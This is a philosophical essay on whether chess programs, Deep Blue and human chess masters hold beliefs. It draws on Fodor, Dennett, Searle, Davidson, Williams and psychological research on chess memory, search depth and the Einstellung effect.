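The program's record of the board fits Fodor's account well. The record can be false. If someone moves the white queen on the wooden board without entering the move, the program will go on protecting a queen on d1 that is no longer there. The program also uses the record in everything it does, from listing moves to scoring positions.

However, many programs search by altering this same record. The program moves the queen to g4, works out what Black might do, and then puts the queen back. The twelve numbers can represent where the pieces are and, a millionth of a second later, where they might go. Anna, the chess player, also pictured her queen on squares where she didn't believe it was. The actual position differs from the others in how the program uses it. The program starts every search from that position, returns to it afterwards, and sends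 its opponent a move that is legal there. Fodor's talk of boxes was meant to capture this sort of difference between the roles one symbol can play.

### Telling the program it is wrong

A boy brings his queen out early in every game, and his coach tells him it's a mistake. The boy may ask why, try a few games with his knights first, find that he wins more often, and warn his sister against the habit. If he does, it is reasonable to say that he believed he should get his queen out early and then changed his mind.

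It isn't obvious what would count as telling the program that early queen moves are a mistake. If we typed that into a file, no part of the program would read it. Losing a hundred games because of its queen wouldn't change how it plays either, unless someone has added a way of learning from results.

A programmer could fix this by leaving queens out of the mobility count. In the example, *B* then falls to 10, and *W* is 16 for the queen's pawn move, 14 for the knight move to c3, and only 9 or 10 for the two best queen moves. The program now advances the pawn. But it also stops giving credit for an active queen late in the game, when an active queen is often what a player needs. The programmer could add an exception for the opening, but that would mean writing a new rule, since the program never contained an opinion about early queen moves to correct.

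By contrast, if we change two bits in the program's record of the board so that the white queen stands on g4 instead of d1, the list of legal moves changes, the scores change, and the program starts responding to threats against g4. It needs no separate instruction for each of these changes. Researchers carry out the same kind of intervention on neural networks. It succeeds easily here because the programmers decided what every bit would stand for.

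The contrast supports Cummins, who thinks a state counts as knowledge or belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. Even if the program did contain the line "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen", he would deny that the program believed it should deploy its queen early. The programmer believed that, and the program merely executes the line, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it should stretch when someone pulls it. Storing the line as text on a disk makes no difference, because the software that runs the chess program reads that text, not the chess program itself.

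Cummins's other example is a system that repairs appliances. Most people know that an appliance won't start unless it's plugged in, so when a toaster won't start, they infer that they should check the plug. An expert checks the plug without going through this reasoning. If an engineer writes the expert's rule into a program as an instruction, the program will check plugs too, but it will lack the fact it would need to infer, for example, that a toaster that has started must be plugged in.

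People don't always pass this test either. Another boy might agree completely with the coach and still have his queen on h5 by the third move. We would probably say that he no longer believes in doing this but can't break the habit. Speakers of English form questions according to rules that most of them could not state and never consult. So Dennett may well be right that nothing inside us expresses many of the beliefs we ascribe to one another. When someone says that a colleague "thinks he should speak first in every meeting", the colleague may never have thought this. If a friend pointed it out, he might be astonished and stop, which the program can't do.

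Dennett could agree with Fodor that the program lacks the belief about the queen without agreeing that an inner symbol is what matters. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett 1991), he denies that everything about how a creature functions could support ascribing one belief to it while it in fact believed something else. How a habit responds to correction is part of how a creature functions, so Dennett could stop ascribing the belief because it leads us to expect changes of mind that never come.

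Chandler thinks they are discussing the wrong attitude. On his reading, the program *wants* its queen out early. Roughly, he says that a system tacitly desires something when it has a trait whose function is to bring that thing about, and no inner state has the function of triggering the trait for that purpose. Some fungi strangle roundworms that rub against them, and we naturally say that a fungus does so because it wants to eat the worm, although nothing in it represents a meal. An advantage of this proposal is that the program's failure to learn from a hundred defeats counts less against it, because we don't expect desires to give way to evidence as beliefs should. But the definition depends on function, and the mobility bonus in the invented program has the function of making pieces active. The early queen is an accident that the programmer would not want. By Chandler's definition, the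 program therefore tacitly desires active pieces but has no desire about the queen in particular.

### Believing whatever follows

To predict a program from the intentional stance, we must ascribe more to it than the facts it has on record. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* points out that supposing a creature believes certain things is useless unless we also suppose it believes what follows from them, because otherwise nothing rules out its doing something utterly stupid. If a mouse sees a cat on the left and cheese on the right, we predict that it will go right because we assume it draws the conclusion from what it sees. Similarly, if a program has recorded the positions of an opposing bishop and its own queen, we expect it to act on the fact that the bishop can take the queen.

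In logic the principle is simple. Writing *Bp* for "the agent believes *p*", it states that

if *Bp* and *B*(*p* → *q*), then *Bq*.

Each application of the principle looks harmless, but nothing limits how often we may apply it. *Belief and Incompleteness*, by the AI researcher Kurt Konolige, begins with two artificial agents who are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first points out that the second must then know whether White can force a win from the opening position. On reflection, the second agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play.

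The agents are right that the rules settle the matter. Chess is a finite game, so either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. An agent that worked out every consequence of the rules would know which of these is true. But there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions, and no computer could search them all. The agents mistakenly assume that someone who believes the rules also believes everything that follows from them. Konolige later developed a model of belief that avoids this mistake. It gives each agent a set of sentences and its own rules of inference, which may be too weak to reach every valid conclusion.

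The problem affects both sides of the dispute about the queen. Dennett accepts that no actual system is perfectly rational, and says we should stop ascribing to a system the consequences it turns out to miss. He admits that prediction gets more awkward with each exception, until we are back at the design stance, asking how the system works. Fodor suggests that a person's merely potential beliefs are whatever follows from her actual thoughts by the rules of inference she accepts. Taken literally, this means that everyone who has learned chess and accepts ordinary logic already has a potential belief about who wins. Fodor says he can tolerate some looseness here, since merely potential beliefs don't cause anything. But a good definition should still distinguish the belief that the bishop can take the queen, which Anna would reach in a moment, from one that nobody will ever reach.

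It is hard to say which beliefs a chess program holds tacitly. Suppose White can force checkmate in six moves. With one second to think, the program looks eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and misses the mate. With a minute, it looks twelve moves ahead, finds the mate and stores it in its table. If a tacit belief is one that a system can swiftly derive, then whether the program already believed there was a mate depends on what counts as swift. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, many programs need hardly any search, because they can look up the result with best play in a database. A program without the database follows the same rules of chess but can't look up the result.

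The habit with the queen isn't tacit in this sense. Cynthia knew she had four bottles of beer in the fridge, so she could have told anyone who asked that she had fewer than 101. The chess program's opponents noticed its habit, but the program itself could not arrive at "I should get my queen out early", however long it searched, because its searches produce only moves and scores.

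## A chess master: how a person stores a position and what she believes about it

Psychologists have had to study a chess master's mistakes, pauses and eye movements to find out what she stores, because they can't read it directly as they could read the code of a conventional chess program.

### Five seconds at the board

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but spent less time on bad moves. De Groot thought Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood more of a position in five seconds than a strong amateur did in a quarter of an hour. He also showed players an unfamiliar position for about five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares.

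Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. The master complained that he couldn't get the sense of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so Chase and Simon tried nine quieter positions, and his score rose from 62 to 81 per cent. He recognised four of the nine from games he knew but did hardly any better on those, so he wasn't simply remembering old games. When Chase and Simon rearranged the pieces of real positions at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

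Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembers familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. To find the boundaries between chunks, they filmed the players and timed the gap between placing one piece and the next. They also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and assumed that each glance took in one chunk. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance tended to defend each other, stand next to each other or have the same colour. In the memory test, consecutive pieces placed within two seconds of each other were related in the same ways, while those separated by a longer pause were mostly related no more than chance would predict. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one colour. On this theory, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the master uses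 to retrieve the details from long-term memory.

The theory also predicted that all three players would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled more. Some of the master's chunks may have been guesses. Once the players had placed the pieces they remembered, they began putting others where they ought to be, and someone who simply sets up a typical master position can get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right. Chase and Simon tried to exclude this phase by looking for very long pauses and runs of errors, but a master's guesses are hard to tell from memories because they are often correct. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hoped that response times would separate stored beliefs from inferred ones, but in this experiment they separate the two only roughly.

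Stronger chess players have a small advantage in recalling even random positions, although textbooks came to report that they have none. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group had beaten the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's own. A player rated 400 points higher, roughly the difference between a good club player and a master, recalls about one more piece from a random position and about five more from a real one. *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* reports that in a test of 36 players, some advantage remained even when the experimenters chose both the pieces and their squares at random.

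The chunking theory can explain why a master remembers random boards better than a weaker player does. A few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, will turn up on a random board by accident, and someone who knows more chunks will recognise more of them. Gobet and Simon's computer simulation likewise recalled more of random boards when it had learned more chunks from real games. The master's advantage is harder to explain with theories that attribute her memory to her grasp of the plans behind a position, since a random board has no such plans.

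In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study had, and they extended the theory to include templates. A template is a large familiar pattern with slots for the details that vary, and a player can fill these slots within seconds. The usual estimate is that a master has stored about 50,000 chunks. Chunks seem to be tied to particular squares, because players recall a position less well when it is mirrored.

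A chunk looks like a representation because it stands for an arrangement of pieces, the player uses it to rebuild the board, and it can be wrong, as when she sees a pattern that isn't quite there. Representationalists can also point out that a disposition to remember real positions well doesn't explain why she pauses where she does. But remembering where the pieces stood is very different from believing that her king is unsafe.

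### How far people look ahead

Researchers in de Groot's tradition thought that a player usually examines fewer than a hundred positions before moving. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) set players more complicated problems and found that strong masters looked much further ahead than weaker players. Some of their figures for masters were ten times those in earlier studies. Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, had 22 players think aloud, as de Groot had. These players searched much faster than earlier players, but the results otherwise supported de Groot. Even a master who examined a thousand positions before moving would search far less than Stockfish, which examines millions every second on an ordinary computer.

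What people say aloud may not show how far ahead they have looked, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated this from the moves people chose. They used a simpler game than chess, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns and the first to get four in a row wins. Their computer model scores a position by counting features such as unfinished rows, and builds a search tree by extending whichever sequence of moves looks best so far. It also drops features at random to imitate lapses of attention. They adjusted the model to fit each person's moves, then used the fitted model to estimate how far ahead that person was looking.

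The model usually fit best with a search depth of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, with the later ones planned only loosely. Players tended to report looking less far ahead than this, and the estimate drops if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. The effect of practice is more certain. Over five sessions, 30 people began to look further ahead and overlook fewer features, and these two changes accounted for nearly all of their improvement.

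People look less far ahead in a game they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested more than a thousand people on a set of 121 board games, nearly all new to the players. When people judged how fair a game would be before playing it, a model that looked one move ahead and simulated about six games matched their answers better than one that looked five moves ahead.

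People form most of their opinions about a position after examining only a few of the possible continuations. This works well if the patterns they have learned lead them to the right moves, but a familiar pattern can also keep them from noticing a better move.

### A shorter win that experts missed

Most serious players know the smothered mate. The attacker gives up the queen next to the enemy king, a rook has to capture it, and a knight then gives checkmate because the rook blocks the king's last way out. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed 34 strong players a position in which White could force either a smothered mate in five moves or a less familiar mate in three. The researchers asked the players for the shortest win and set no time limit.

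All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. All six grandmasters and three of the six international masters found the shorter mate, which took three moves, but only two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters did. Those who failed typically gave up after eight or nine seconds. When the experimenters moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had failed found the shorter mate, so they could find it when nothing more familiar distracted them. Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions, guessed that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter one, and one of these experts said that no master would miss it.

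Eye movements help to explain what went wrong. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes an experiment in which candidate masters said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. They spent little time looking at the squares they needed for the shorter win. The first idea seems to have kept directing their attention after they thought they had put it aside.

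People can abandon a familiar idea when it fails. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it and gradually shifted their attention away from it. The smothered mate is harder to abandon because it works, so the player sees no reason to keep looking. A conventional program that examines every line three moves deep before going any deeper would find the shorter mate first, however famous the smothered mate was.

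### An unsafe king

Suppose Anna, a chess master, is playing White in a tournament. Her king is on g1, behind pawns on f2, g3 and h2. A bishop usually stands on g2 in this arrangement, but she exchanged hers ten moves ago. Black has a bishop on b7, aimed at g2 along an open diagonal, and a queen on d7 with a clear path to h3. Anna thinks her king is unsafe.

She can say why she is worried. If Black's queen reaches h3, it will threaten mate on g2, where the bishop on b7 would protect it. For the same reasons, she might exchange queens or push her f-pawn one square to block the bishop's diagonal. Someone could talk her out of her worry for the moment by pointing out that Black's queen can't leave d7, because it is the only piece stopping her rook from giving mate on e8.

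A master takes in much of this very quickly. ChessBase, a chess news site, gives the example of a castled king with a bishop in front of it. At a glance, a master recognises the group, knows which opening it probably came from, and sees what the bishop attacks and which pawn the knight beside it defends. Chase and Simon found 18 strong attacks, mostly on a king, in 14 positions. In 11 of these attacks, their master had recalled at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk, but he rarely recalled the pieces under attack with them. Anna might likewise remember Black's queen and bishop as a pair, and would then have to connect them with her king.

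She also combines her belief with what she knows about things off the board. She has played this opponent before and knows that he avoids complications, so she may decide it is safe to move elsewhere. If she has only two minutes left, she may block the diagonal at once rather than work out whether she needs to. If a draw would win her the tournament, she may offer one. She also knows that this is a game and that losing her king would harm nobody.

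The master can use her belief in each of these ways without specific preparation because she understands what an unsafe king means and knows something about opponents, clocks and tournaments. She passes the test of combining beliefs across many tasks better than any system described so far. She may be less good at reporting how she formed the belief, since she recognises chunks so fast that she probably can't observe herself doing it. She may have worked out some of the reasons she gives afterwards.

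### Beliefs in fragments

The candidate masters who gave up said sincerely that the smothered mate was the shortest win. After the bishop was moved, they took two minutes on average to find the mate they had missed. They already had the knowledge they needed to find it, but the smothered mate had kept them from using it. It would still be odd to say they had believed all along that this mate was there. They also mistakenly thought they were looking for alternatives while their eyes stayed on the familiar solution.

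This also happens outside chess. Someone asked for an English word ending in "mt" may be stuck for minutes, yet she says yes at once if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". She can use what she knows to answer the second question but not yet to answer the first. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo suggest that we list what information a person can use for which purpose, instead of listing what she believes.

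David Lewis, another philosopher, found a contradiction in his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He concluded that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, each of them consistent, which guided him on different occasions and never all at once. When he put them together, he decided that both the street and the railway ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

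Fragments would also explain why people don't believe everything that follows from what they believe. If *p* is in one fragment and *p* → *q* is in another, the person may not infer *q* until something brings the two together. Dennett could then treat each fragment as fairly rational even when the whole person isn't. But we can explain any inconsistency after the fact by supposing one more fragment, so defenders of the proposal need to say in advance where the divisions fall.

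Chess is a possible place to look for fragmented beliefs. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) compared experts of similar strength who specialised in different openings. The players were better at recalling positions and solving problems from their own openings. This predictable result shows only that they knew more about some positions than others, as a doctor may know more about hearts than about feet without having a fragmented mind. To show fragmentation, a player would have to accept a principle in one opening and reject it in another without noticing the conflict.

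People may act against what they say without having conflicting beliefs. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon say it will hold them, but step onto it as if it might not. The philosopher Tamar Gendler thinks they believe only that it is safe, and that their nervousness comes from a more primitive, automatic state, which she calls an "alief". A dispositionalist could say instead that they match the profile of someone who believes the glass is safe, in most ways but not all. The same two explanations are available for the boy who agrees with his coach but still brings his queen out early.

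People can often correct these failures once someone points them out. Lewis corrected his map, and a candidate master who sees the three-move mate no longer thinks the smothered mate is the shortest win. The walkway case is harder to correct, because a visitor can know exactly how thick the glass is and still grip the rail.

### One position, two records

Here is Anna's position as she might store it, and as a conventional program with a hand-written evaluation function would:

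| | Anna | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces are | Several chunks, some larger than others, which she can check by looking at the board | Twelve 64-bit numbers, or 768 bits in all |
| The castled king | One familiar pattern with the bishop missing | A 1 for g1 in the number for White's king, and 1s for f2, g3 and h2 in the number for White's pawns |
| The threat on g2 | A queen and bishop that she recognises as an attack, and a few moves that she checks | Checkmate at the end of some of the many lines it searches |
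| The king's safety | An opinion she can explain, separate from her view of who has more pieces | A penalty, perhaps −0.6, that it adds to everything else |
| How the position arose | A memory of exchanging the bishop, possibly with regret | Labels for earlier positions, which it keeps so that it can detect repetition |
| The same pieces in random places | Hard to remember | As easy to store as any other position |

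Anna's record of the position and the program's can both be false, but they go wrong in different ways. If Anna sets up the position from memory the next day, she may wrongly put the bishop on g2 because it usually stands there. The program has no such tendency, and a fault that changes one bit of its record may produce a position that no player would find plausible.

The program comes closest to having Anna's opinion of her king when it calculates the penalty. Like her, it may check whether there are pawns in front of the king and whether enemy pieces are aimed at the squares around it. Then it subtracts the penalty from the score. If White is a pawn ahead and has a penalty of 0.6, the total is +0.4, which is also what White might get for two active knights and a perfectly safe king. The search can use the total but can't recover the reasons for it. If a student asks Anna why she doesn't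 take another pawn, she can say that she is worried about g2, whereas the program can only display the line of play it has calculated, in which Black's queen goes to h3.

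## Deep Blue and the argument that it did not know it was playing chess

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won two games, lost one and drew three. It worked by search and evaluation, like the program with the early queen, but on a far larger scale. Its 480 custom chips examined some 200 million positions a second, and its evaluation function used about 8,000 features of a position. Grandmasters had supplied its library of openings and helped to tune the system. Deep Blue could not see the board or move the pieces, so a member of the IBM team sat across from Kasparov, typed in his moves and made the computer's moves on the board.

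Kasparov had to ask himself what Deep Blue was trying to do, so a pure interpretationist would say that it had beliefs about chess. This way of interpreting the program misled him at least once. Late in the first game, a bug sent Deep Blue into a loop, and it got out by playing a legal move at random. Kasparov didn't know about the bug and attributed the strange move to superior intelligence. People misread one another's slips too, so this doesn't count for much against the method. Searle thinks the method would prove nothing even if it never failed. In his view, Deep Blue did not know that it was playing chess, and no program could have made it know.

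### The chess room

Searle first made his argument about language, in a 1980 paper excerpted by MIT (2015). His target was programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. He uses the rules to choose which characters to pass out in response to those that come in, identifying them only by shape. He doesn't know that the incoming characters are a story and questions about it, or that the ones he passes out are the answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still has no idea that the story mentions a hamburger.

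The philosopher Roland Puccetti, commenting on Searle's paper in 1980, applied the argument to chess. He imagined an intelligent man from a part of Chad where nobody plays the game. The man sits at a console that shows letters and numbers. He is told to first press P-K4, which advances a pawn, and then to look through the continuations that appear and reject any with a score below +1. By following these instructions, he carries out a small search and plays reasonable chess without knowing that he is playing anything.

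Searle described a chess room of his own in 1999, when he wrote about Deep Blue in The New York Review of Books. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Running a chess program consists of changing symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. A man could follow all of those rules without understanding chess.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding chess.
4. Deep Blue had nothing else that could have supplied the understanding.
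5. So Deep Blue did not understand chess and had no beliefs about it.

The first step is a fair description of what computers do. The second is true of Deep Blue's program only in principle, because a man who handled one position a second would need more than six years to do what Deep Blue did in one second. Most of us probably picture him with something like a phrase book, so it is hard to trust our intuition about what he would understand. Still, it isn't clear why he would learn that the symbols were about chess by working faster.

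The fourth step depends on Searle's view that brains produce understanding through their particular causal powers, and that a machine would need equal powers to do the same. He accepts that an artificial device could in principle have such powers, but argues that a program alone can't provide them. In a 2010 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he restated the point, saying that computation is purely formal, that minds have contents, and that a system doesn't get contents just by computing. If he is right, being neural networks doesn't bring Deep Blue's successors any closer to understanding, since a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

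Chess may suit the argument less well than Chinese does. Someone who knew every rule for combining the word "hamburger" with other words, but had never come across food, would be missing a lot about hamburgers. There is much less to know about a bishop beyond how it moves, since anything, even a coat button, can serve as one if the players agree to move it along diagonals. So if the man's book sets out which symbols may replace which, once he has mastered it he knows how bishops move, though under another name. He still doesn't know that this is a game, that someone on the other side of the wall is trying to win it, or that he has won.

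Puccetti also discussed an actual program, Chess 4.5. Its programmers had written that it understood things such as why leaving a piece attacked and undefended was bad. Yet in an ending where White had only a king and was about to capture Black's last pawn, the program couldn't recognize that the game must be a draw once only the kings were left. In a tournament it would have kept searching, perhaps twelve moves deep, counting both sides' moves. Puccetti asked why anyone should credit it with understanding threats if it didn't understand that. This objection is less worrying than the chess room, because a better program can avoid the mistake. Deep Blue could look up the result of any ending with five or fewer pieces. Also, a child could miss the same draw and still have beliefs about chess.

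Defenders of the "systems reply" accept that the man in the room understands nothing, but say that the whole system, which also includes the rule book and his notes, understands. Searle answers by having the man memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The system is now part of the man, so Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand, neither does the system. That inference is doubtful, because something inside a person can be in a different state from the person, as when a pregnant woman is awake while the child inside her is asleep. Searle's stronger argument is that nobody has given a reason to think the inner system understands, apart from its correct answers, and whether correct answers are enough is the question in dispute.

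The man who has memorised Deep Blue's program can't say whether anything is attacking his queen, even though the calculation he has just finished depended on a bishop's attack on it. His knowledge is in fragments, as Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were, but he could connect them as soon as someone told him which symbol stood for the queen. Deep Blue couldn't, because it had no other knowledge of queens, games or opponents to connect with its calculation.

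### Borrowed meaning

Searle also objects that the systems reply would make his stomach a thinker, since one can describe digestion as a program with inputs and outputs. A defender can reply that a stomach has nothing like Deep Blue's record of the board, which could be false and which the program used for every move. Searle thinks the record was about chess only because people treated it that way. Philosophers call this derived meaning, as when the printed word "bishop" gets its meaning from how readers use it. They contrast it with original meaning, such as that of Anna's thought that the bishop attacks her queen, which is about the bishop without anyone having to interpret it.

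Searle compares the meaning of Deep Blue's voltages to the value of money. A banknote has its chemical composition whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth something only because people accept it. Deep Blue's voltages were also physical facts, but he thinks they stood for a white queen only because people agreed that they did. He says it would have made no difference to the computer if they had stood for baseball plays or dance steps instead.

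It would be hard to interpret Deep Blue's symbols as being about baseball. Deep Blue generated its moves with an eight-by-eight grid of circuits laid out like a chessboard, and the activity in that grid followed the rules of chess through millions of positions. As McCarthy argued about ciphers, we shouldn't expect to find a second solution for so long a message. But this shows only that the symbols matched chess. They would have matched it equally well if someone had run the program in an empty building with invented moves. To be about the game with Kasparov, they had to be connected with that game.

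Dretske thought that present-day computers lacked such connections. A person's word "dog" is linked to the sight and sound of dogs, whereas a line of code saying that dogs are animals is not. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), an exchange with William Rapaport, Larry Hauser replies that the link can be very thin. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and Helen Keller, deaf and blind, wrote books about things she had never seen or heard. Deep Blue's link with the board, through an IBM employee's eyes and fingers, was also thin, but a woman who plays chess by post learns her opponent's moves in much the same way. A camera wouldn't satisfy Searle, who thinks it would only supply the computer with more symbols.

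Dennett rejects the contrast between original and derived meaning. He thinks natural selection designed us much as engineers design machines, so our meaning is derived too. But a machine's symbols can get their meaning from an engineer's thoughts, and natural selection has no thoughts. At some point in our history, then, meaning must have arisen without being derived from earlier meaning. This may help the case for machines, since it suggests that a machine could also acquire meaning from its own dealings with the world, perhaps by learning.

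Searle often says that the symbols meant nothing *to the computer*. Hauser suspects that this means only that the computer wasn't conscious, and Searle does begin his account of the match by saying that Kasparov was consciously looking at a chessboard while Deep Blue was doing nothing of the kind. Hauser argues that any test we use to exclude machines must also apply to people, and none of us can check that anyone else is conscious. This seems to me to dismiss the requirement too quickly. We can't check directly, but other people have brains and bodies like ours, which is some evidence that they are conscious.

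### Aeroplanes and neurons

The computer scientist Drew McDermott also thought that Deep Blue was unintelligent, but for a different reason. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) points out that it could win a game but couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He rejects the complaint that it merely searched "blindly", because any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, and each of Kasparov's neurons was as blind as any of Deep Blue's chips. If a grandmaster compared a position with 10,000 others she had studied, we would call it insight because the right one would just occur to her, whereas we could watch a computer work through all 10,000. McDermott concludes that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

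Dennett goes further in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), describing Kasparov's brain as a massively parallel search engine with excellent ways of avoiding unpromising lines. He asks what neurons know about chess, and sees no evidence that Kasparov's methods were very different from Deep Blue's. This is hard to accept given the experiments on chess masters, who consciously examine only a few positions. Dennett could say that a vast unconscious search lies behind those few, but nobody has found one. His argument about neurons doesn't depend on such a search, since none of the cells in Kasparov's brain understood chess, however it chose its moves.

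Searle argues that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and that a simulation of thinking is no closer to thought. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates adding two numbers gives their actual sum, and Deep Blue actually won games of chess. So we have to decide whether believing is more like flying, which a machine can do in its own way, or like digesting, which requires particular chemical changes. An interpretationist will say it is like flying. A representationalist will require the right kind of inner process, but has no obvious reason to require that it happen in living cells.

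### The missing coin

The philosopher Donald Davidson denies beliefs to creatures without language, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. In *Rational Animals*, he imagines believing there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. To be surprised, he must not only change his belief but also realise that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson argues that anyone with beliefs must be open to such surprises, and so must have the concept of a belief as something that may be false.

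He then argues that this concept requires language. Two people who talk about the same thing, and sometimes disagree, have a use for the distinction between how each of them thinks it is and how it is. Davidson admits that he can't show this is the only way to acquire the distinction, but he offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could tell which direction an object was in, but would have to move to a second place to work out its distance. Another speaker provides something like that second place.

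Kasparov had such a surprise during the match. He resigned the second game because he thought he was lost, and the next day his friends told him that he could apparently have forced a draw. Deep Blue seems to have missed the draw too, but it had no way of finding out that it had been wrong. A chess program may change a score from +2 to 0 when it searches further, and many programs take extra time when a score falls sharply, but nothing in the program represents the old score as a mistake about the position.

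Davidson also discusses a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew no better might reasonably explain its path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, but Davidson says this explanation would be wrong, because the missile moves as it does because of its builders' desires and beliefs. Appealing to the builders works less well for Deep Blue. They wanted it to win, but they couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves and often didn't know which move it would choose. Their beliefs explain why it played good chess, but not why it moved a particular rook.

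Davidson accepts that animals lack beliefs too. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves up a maple, and the dog barks at the oak. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson sees no way to tell whether the dog also thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, which is the same oak, or whether it has any of the general beliefs about trees that it would need to have a belief about a tree at all.

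Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that Davidson's argument uses "the concept of belief" in more than one sense. Psychologists often test for a full grasp of false belief by asking a child where someone will look for a toy that was moved without their knowledge. Children usually fail until they are about four, though by then they have been talking, and apparently believing things, for years. If the concept requires only some sense that the world may differ from what one expected, animals and babies may have it without language. Babies stare at a toy that seems to pass through a solid wall, though Davidson might say they are startled rather than surprised. Roskies concludes that no single sense makes all of Davidson's premises true.

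To meet Davidson's requirement, a machine would need to treat its earlier judgements as possibly wrong and discuss them with others. However fluently it talked, he thought we would also need to see how its words were connected with things in a world it shared with us. He thought it could have acquired those connections only through a history of dealing with those things and with other speakers.

### Keeping quiet and lying

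In his essay "Deciding to Believe", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that takes in information about its surroundings and prints statements about them. He doubted that it would have beliefs, because its statements would come straight from its inner states. People can keep their beliefs to themselves, or lie about them, so a belief must be separate from the report of it. Williams was more willing to say that such a machine knows things. We might say that a ticket machine "knows" which trains are running and mean only that it reliably has the information.

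Deep Blue was much like Williams's machine. Its score for a position came straight from its calculations, and it couldn't have displayed a falsely high score to frighten Kasparov. IBM, not the machine, kept the logs of those calculations from him during the match, which McDermott compares to not letting him bug the hotel room where his opponent talked strategy. If a programmer had made Deep Blue display false scores, the programmer would have been deceiving Kasparov. To meet Williams's requirement, the machine would have to work out for itself, from what it took to be true and what it wanted, that a false report would help. A program that bluffs at poker might come closer to doing this.

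Animals without language make no statements, but some can behave in ways that hide what they know. A dog may stay away from a buried bone while another dog is watching. A hungry newborn cries, but by the age of three a child can hide a biscuit and say that she hasn't seen it. If the requirement is taken strictly, newborns fail it and some animals partly meet it.

Williams also held that beliefs aim at truth, which is why we can't acquire them simply by deciding to. If someone offered Anna a thousand pounds to believe that a queen is worth less than a knight, she could say so but couldn't make herself believe it. The rules of the match let IBM alter Deep Blue between games. If the team had set the queen's value below the knight's, the machine would have played the next game using that value, and it would not have raised it again however many queens it lost.

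### Answering to the board

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". He later used chess to explain what he thought was missing. Suppose Anna sees her opponent's rook on a square that it couldn't have reached. Before playing on, she has to ask whether she has misremembered the position, whether somebody has knocked the table, or whether her opponent is cheating. If she finds no explanation, she has to stop treating the position as part of a game of chess. For Haugeland, having thoughts about chess pieces requires this kind of commitment to not accepting what the rules make impossible, because without it nothing would count for the thinker as being wrong about the pieces.

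Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, develops the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning" and contrasts it with "judgment". A system that judges can tell the world apart from its own picture of the world, and corrects the picture when the two differ, because it cares about the world itself.

Deep Blue had only its internal record of the game. If the operator had typed a legal move that Kasparov hadn't made, the computer would have kept playing from the wrong position, at least until a later move turned out to be impossible. When its calculations went wrong in the first game, it made a random move because its programmers wanted it to keep playing. A person who had lost track of the position would at least know she was guessing. Losing didn't matter to the machine either. Dennett points out that computers can't be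 bored or embarrassed and don't know when to accept a draw, a decision that requires human players to remember that life is short and that other things matter more than chess.

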